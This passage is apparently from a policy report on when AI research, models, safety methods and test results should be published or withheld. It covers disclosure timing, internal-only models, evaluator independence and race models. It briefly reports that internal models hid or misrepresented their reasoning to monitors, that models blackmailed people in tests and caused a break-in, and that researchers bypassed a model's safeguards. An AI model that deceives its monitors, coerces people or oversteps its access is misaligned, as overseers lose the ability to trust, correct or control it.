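| Could attackers find it without a publication? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Many could copy a published model, but few could have had the original idea |
| Is there an effective defence? | Usually a fix within weeks | Only a partial one, since people recognise each other by voice |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Yes, often through automatic updates | Only by monitoring calls or changing how people do business |

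It is also unclear whom researchers should warn before publishing. No one is responsible for people's tendency to believe what they hear in the way that Microsoft is responsible for a flaw in Windows.

Attackers can learn to evade AI detectors, which people often suggest as the solution. The designers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Large technology companies, which would have to run many such defences, also employ enough AI researchers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, so publication helps them less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't weigh the other benefits of science, so a paper could harm security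 on balance and still be worth publishing.

AI has since weakened the case for early disclosure in computer security too. That case depends on fixes reaching users before attackers can exploit the flaws. In the Firefox experiments by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each took less than two days, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. Each Firefox attack cost about $1,000, but preparing the experiments cost more than $100,000, so a beginner would have to spend more than the per-attack figure.

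The finding changes when developers should disclose a fix. Suppose users receive it a week after it becomes public. If attackers need three weeks to exploit the flaw, the delay does no harm, but if they need two days, users are exposed for five days. Firefox and Chrome already send out updates weekly, and Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to deploy. A short period of secrecy now makes sense even in computer security, the field that inspired AI's arguments for openness, provided that the secrecy ends when the fix reaches users.

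### Testing the rules

Whether a rule for withholding research is worthwhile depends on how long others would take to rediscover the result, whether they would also withhold it, who loses follow-on work, and whether secrecy hides risks from outsiders.

| Rule | What it gains, given the rediscovery lag | Does it need others' restraint? | Who loses follow-on work | Does it hide risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
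| Staged release | Time to study weaker versions, if rivals don't release a strong one first | Yes, for a few months | People who need the largest version, for a while | Little, if the developer describes the full model |
| Delay | At most the rediscovery lag | Yes, until publication | All outsiders, for a while | Yes, for a while |
| Review | Nothing by itself, but it can reserve secrecy for results with long lags | Yes, because a board binds only its own company | People who would build on the withheld papers | Less, if the board publishes its reasons |
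| Interface access | Time until a comparable open model appears | Yes, because one open release is enough to end it | People who study or retrain a model's internals | Partly, since outsiders can test behaviour but not inspect training |
| Keeping a result private | Time until rediscovery, which the developer may never hear about | Yes, indefinitely | Everyone outside | Yes |

The effect of a six-month publication delay depends on how long others would take to find the result themselves. Suppose a company finds a better training method that a rival would find independently in four months and keep private, and that a university safety team would need ten months to find. Compared with immediate publication, the delay would set the rival back four months and the safety team six.

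| | Rediscovery lag | Held back by a four-month delay | Held back by a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| University safety team | 10 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The last two months of withholding delay the safety team by two months without slowing the rival. If each group's milestone shifts by the same amount as its access to the method, publishing at once instead of after six months has a D of 6 − 4 = +2 months.

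Even the four months of secrecy may help little. If the rival is waiting for chips that arrive in month five, it couldn't have used the method any sooner. If the company needs five months to build a protection, the protection will be a month late. The best open models have recently been about three to seven months behind the frontier, so many six-month delays could have this problem.

Limited access has sometimes given defenders useful time. The defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those vulnerabilities may not all have been fixed, and the company is judging its own policy. Still, the defenders had a specific use for the head start, and they had several months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

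Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but only for two weeks. It used the time to strengthen safeguards and let selected security partners test the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Two weeks was too short to make the safeguards hard to bypass, and it gave defenders much less time to find and repair flaws than Anthropic's approach had.

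Withholding a result also achieves little if other developers publish it. If five groups can produce the same result, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The least cautious group therefore determines whether the result becomes public. A competitor can use the delay to launch its own version before anyone has built protections.

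The GPT-2 case suggests that one developer's caution can influence other developers' release decisions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the designers of Grover both adopted staged release, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the largest version of GPT-2 but decided not to release it, to support the new norm. But this restraint lasted only months, and the stakes were low. It would be harder to sustain among companies competing for billions of dollars.

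### Power, scrutiny and convenient reasons

Withholding research usually hurts small groups most. Wartime secrecy orders most affected small firms and those without government contracts, and Crootof warns that closed publication in AI similarly favours large institutions. If only a few companies know how to build the best models, they also gain power over everyone who depends on those models. Wasil and colleagues reply that fewer competitors would mean less pressure to cut corners on safety. They admit that this works only if the leading companies are responsible, which is hard for outsiders to check.

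Secrecy can also hold back research on protections. OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from its larger models were more accurate and reliable, which put outsiders without those models at a disadvantage in building their own. It partly solved this by publishing sample texts from the larger models months before releasing the weights. A developer can often help defenders by releasing something less dangerous than the model itself.

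Developers can also cite safety to justify secrecy that would be profitable anyway. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders have difficulty telling the two motives apart. Crootof responds that a developer can explain what a system can do and why the developer is withholding it, so that others can challenge those reasons. This worked fairly well for GPT-2, because critics could use the paper and a small version of the model to argue that the danger was exaggerated. With GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding its methods, and outsiders could not judge how much each had mattered.

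Preventing misuse is a less convincing explanation for withholding information if a company also withholds it from independent researchers who have agreed to keep it confidential. However, the company may just be worried about leaks.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

In late 2026, some people at the leading companies were considering whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debate told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

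Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it and stops rivals from training their own models on its answers. But if the company announces what the model has done, competitors learn that such a model is possible. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

Many of Mills's sources worried that developers might lose control of the models, a danger this policy doesn't address. It can arise as soon as a company starts using a model itself. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders who can't use these models have to rely on the companies or on anonymous employees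 to learn about such behaviour.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins during training and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees still feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

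An internal-only policy could also make the leading companies more powerful. Their staff would have the best models for AI research while everyone else used weaker ones, so the gap might grow with each generation. One proposal would keep the full models inside the companies and sell narrower products based on them for science, mathematics and business. That would spread some of the benefits, but safety researchers still could not study the full models. Stopping the training of new models would avoid this problem and the danger inside the companies, but only as long as their rivals stopped too.

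## Rules for sharing safety methods, test results and progress data

A company that keeps its training methods and strongest models private can still publish how it makes its models safe, how they behave in tests and how fast its research is moving. Other developers can apply a safety method to their own models. Governments and customers need test results to judge whether a company is taking enough care. Progress data, such as how much AI agents speed up a company's research, matter most to people who have to prepare for future AI.

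### Why companies keep safety methods private

A company gives away an advantage when it publishes a method that makes AI agents more reliable, because reliability attracts business customers. Publishing some methods, like RLHF, would also make rivals' models more useful. If a company reports that its own model blackmails people in tests, the bad publicity will fall on that company, even if its competitors' models do the same. Plenty of other work stays unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and the result may be a small improvement.

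The evidence that companies hold back safety research for commercial reasons is mostly testimony. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff looking for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Former Google DeepMind researchers similarly told Heikkilä and Morris, for an article in the Financial Times, that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'.

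These are the recollections of a few people, and the leading companies still publish some of the most cited safety papers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they withhold. Even a full count of unpublished papers would miss part of the effect because, according to the former OpenAI employee, people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

As with capability research, the effect of withholding a safety method depends on how long others take to rediscover it. If a company keeps secret a way to catch agents that hide their reasoning, a rival may run its agents without that safeguard until it discovers the method itself, and those agents might harm people outside both companies.

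### Sharing among companies

Companies could share safety methods with each other without publishing them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of their training runs only to governments, but share test results, reports of accidents and near misses, and methods for reducing risk with governments, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it also contributed.

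This rule works best when companies know different things. One may be good at testing models and another at spotting malicious customers. The rule gives a company that is ahead in everything little reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also concede that it is hard to separate ways to reduce risk from capabilities, because a good alignment technique can be both.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could quickly spread safety methods to the companies with the most dangerous models. But sharing only among companies would exclude university researchers, who would usually take longest to rediscover a method, and outside critics, who might notice that it doesn't work.

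### Requiring small open models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments make every frontier developer release a small version of each new model, which outsiders could study without access to the frontier model itself. The company would train the small model on the same data as the original and then on the original's answers. It would have between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters. One to three months after the original came out, the company would release the small model's weights, a general description of the data and either the training scripts or equivalent documentation.

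Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian estimate that a miniature with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. A miniature of that size could belong to a model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, a range meant to conceal the original's size.

The proposal depends on whether findings from a small model also apply to a large one. In one experiment it cites, researchers suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters using a "steering vector", a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The behaviour had appeared nearly every time someone triggered it, and afterwards appeared less than 5 percent of the time. Another team moved steering vectors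 from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

In these experiments the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but under the proposal it would be 20 to 200 times the size. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for, whereas a frontier model might have a dangerous behaviour that the smaller model is too weak to show.

Miniatures could also help rivals more than the proposal assumes. The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 came close to R1's mathematics score, and at 4.8 percent of R1's size it would just have qualified as a miniature. A miniature near the bottom of the size range would help rivals less and still suit interpretability researchers, who seldom need a strong model. Its advantage for them over existing open models is that it would share a particular frontier model's training data, and perhaps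 its flaws.

### What companies must publish about tests and incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers may remove trade secrets but must describe in general terms what they removed and why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Those reports are confidential, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office rather than to the public.

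American federal rules have become less visible. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House later drew up a voluntary AI security framework but did not publish it. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

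These laws are more specific about when to report than about which tests to report. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish tests of a model both before and after they add safeguards. To illustrate this, they measured four older models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

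| Model | Correct answers about dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 has a knowledge score similar to GPT-4o's and a compliance rate similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so neither measure alone shows how dangerous it is. A thief who stole o1's weights and removed its safeguards would get a more knowledgeable assistant than one who did the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. A company can test its own models' knowledge without safeguards, and if it published both scores, rivals would learn almost nothing about how it trained the models.

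### Who controls what evaluators publish

Companies' own test results are more credible if outsiders can check them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quoted two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

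The dispute was over embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that those staff could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

According to Stan, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

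The fear of leaks is reasonable, since someone who has seen a training method will still know it when they start work elsewhere. But a right to approve a report is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control, even if that right applies only to new firms. OpenAI's approach is better, though a short deletion can matter more than a long one. A stronger rule would let the company remove technical details but never a conclusion, and would let the evaluator say whether a deletion had weakened the evidence for a conclusion. Disputes would remain even under this rule, because what companies treat as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings who spoke to Reuters.

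In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recounts how METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers until the companies had finished removing secrets, which took months. When METR could consult more people, they raised considerations that the small group had missed. Restrictions on publication can therefore make an evaluation worse as well as less informative.

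### OpenAI's data on its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how AI agents were changing its research, to inform the public and "encourage a norm of public disclosure". It argued that governments should require all leading companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

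These figures measure how much the agents ran, not how much they achieved. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had far more chips. If agents cut six days of work in a ten-day project to one, the whole project takes five days. Research is then twice as fast, even though the agents' part is six times as fast.

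OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. A rival learns little from such figures that it couldn't find out by trying agents itself, but a government has no other way to get them.

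The September data also show that after OpenAI restricted its new Astra models in August because of their hacking abilities, the chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent within a week. But researchers moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A government planning to slow AI by restricting particular models would want to know this, and could have learned it only from a company's internal records.

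OpenAI chose what to measure and can stop publishing at any time, though it says it will continue while protecting its security and trade secrets. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss by publishing its own loss curve, which suggests that a norm of disclosure could spread, at least while the figures make companies look strong.

### Whether better information speeds up AI

Publishing what models can do might persuade people to invest more in them. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, accepted this in 2023 but argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the benefits were probably five to ten times as large as the harm. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments seldom act on dangers they haven't seen evidence of. The people advancing AI fastest already know from experience what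 models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else.

Christiano also argued that extra investment now partly slows progress later. If a field has received little money, the first investors make the easy improvements, and later investors find fewer left. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. Let r be the number of days that come back and v the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net loss from a one-day speed-up is then

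1 − r × v

Christiano guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much (v = 2) once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study real failures. With r = 0.5, the loss is then zero. Christiano considered any r between 0 and 0.9 reasonable, and the result ranges from a full day lost at r = 0 to 0.8 of a day gained at r = 0.9.

Christiano notes that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up all progress by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer. It is positive only where investment is unusually low. This was true of agents in 2023, when companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on agents. Investment in agents is no longer unusually low, so this part of the argument is weaker now.

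The other part has probably become stronger. Christiano pointed out that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that models do better when they reason step by step. If people rediscover ideas like this so quickly, publishing test results can't bring them forward by much. Meanwhile, the leading companies now have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones, so outsiders know less about the frontier than they did when they could try the best models themselves. The ratio of five to ten is still a wild guess, as Christiano called it, and he had helped set up the group whose tests were under discussion.

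### When revealing capabilities calms a race

Rivals read published test results too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is k = x − s. State i wins with probability

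e^(m × kᵢ) ÷ (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

The winner then uses the technology, which causes a disaster for both sides with probability 1 − s. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. η measures how much each state prefers its own safe win to its rival's.

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is, so cutting safety helps a state much only when m is high. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent when m is 1, to 65 percent when m is 6, and to 88 percent when m is 20.

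When states reveal their capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart can be more cautious, because the one behind can't catch up by taking risks and the leader doesn't need to take them, but states that turn out to be level have a strong reason to take risks with safety. When m is extremely high, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.09 gives 0.1, or a 90 percent chance of disaster if the leader wins.

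The calming effect is stronger on average across all possible gaps, unless the race is very decisive. In an example with η = 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | The missile race of the 1950s (high risk) |
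| Capabilities public | The space race (high risk) | Most states without nuclear weapons (low risk) |

In the 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers picked them as illustrations.

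AI today has some features of the dangerous case. The leading companies are close together, and scaling laws make the return on extra computing power fairly predictable, which suggests a high m. But the model assumes a single winner, even though several AI companies can prosper at once. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

A government can get the benefits that Christiano describes without giving rivals a precise ranking. Companies could report whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which Bowen and colleagues recommend as a minimum, instead of publishing its exact score. They could also release progress data on the same date, so that no company can react to another's figures before reporting its own.

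### Total research transparency

*Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for an arms-control agreement under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. To make the agreement enforceable, both countries would accept what the plan calls total research transparency. According to Cotra, everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and scaling curves, and could run the same experiments. Only model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information would stay secret, even from the researchers.

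Cotra argues that this openness would make AI much easier to govern. Evaluators wouldn't have to justify each question in advance. Checking whether a company followed a rule would mean looking at its work, and researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive, could report violations immediately. A company would also find it much harder to train a model with a secret loyalty to its owners.

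The plan would greatly increase the spread of capabilities. Any developer with enough chips, including a third country or a secret project that had never joined the agreement, could use every new method the day it was published. Keeping the weights secure would stop people without enough chips from simply running the models, but it wouldn't stop a government from training its own. Cotra acknowledges that the plan would wipe out valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. A government that later changed its mind could not undo the sharing, because others would already know the methods.

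Whether total transparency is dangerous depends on whether the rest of the agreement still lets a state gain by cutting corners. Total transparency would bring the United States and China roughly level and let both know it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that is the most dangerous position for a decisive race, whereas in Gan's model full sharing slows the race. A state gains little by cutting corners if inspectors can catch it and the agreement limits how many chips it can use. Without such limits, total transparency could start a race.

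A narrower exchange might be easier to negotiate. In the mathematical model of *The IAEA Solution*, the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. Because the leader trades its knowledge for the other state's restraint, it has a reason to publish selectively instead of publishing everything. Cotra also expects something more limited than the full plan, based on outside auditors, and considers this a second-best way to find out whether AI systems deserve trust.

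### A rule for each type of information

The evidence supports different rules for different types of information. In the table, a gain to capabilities means help for frontier developers, except where an entry refers to followers.

| Information | Likely gain to safety | Likely gain to capabilities | Strength of the evidence | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods with little commercial use | Large, because every developer can apply them | Small | Moderate: few documented cases of such papers advancing capabilities | Publish by default |
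| Safety methods that also make models more useful | Large where developers lack them | Days to weeks, and more for followers | Weak: rival estimates for one method, RLHF | Share with other developers and outside experts, then publish after a fixed delay |
| Small models that resemble frontier ones | Moderate, mainly for interpretability | Small, but larger for followers | Weak: researchers tested transfer only between models of similar size | Try it voluntarily, with models near the bottom of the size range |
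| Test results before and after safeguards | Large for governments, customers and evaluators | Very small | Moderate: a clear argument with illustrative data | Require both, and let evaluators publish their conclusions |
| Incidents and near misses | Large, because others can avoid the same failure | Very small | Weak: the few public accounts come from the companies themselves or their evaluators | Tell governments at once, and publish an account when it no longer helps attackers |
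| Overall progress data | Moderate, as early warning | Small, though they could intensify a close race | Weak: informed guesses and a theoretical model | Require regular figures from all leading companies on the same date |
| Training methods, code and experiments | Large if governments enforce limits | Very large, especially for followers with many chips | Weak: untested theory | Share fully only under an agreement that inspectors can verify |
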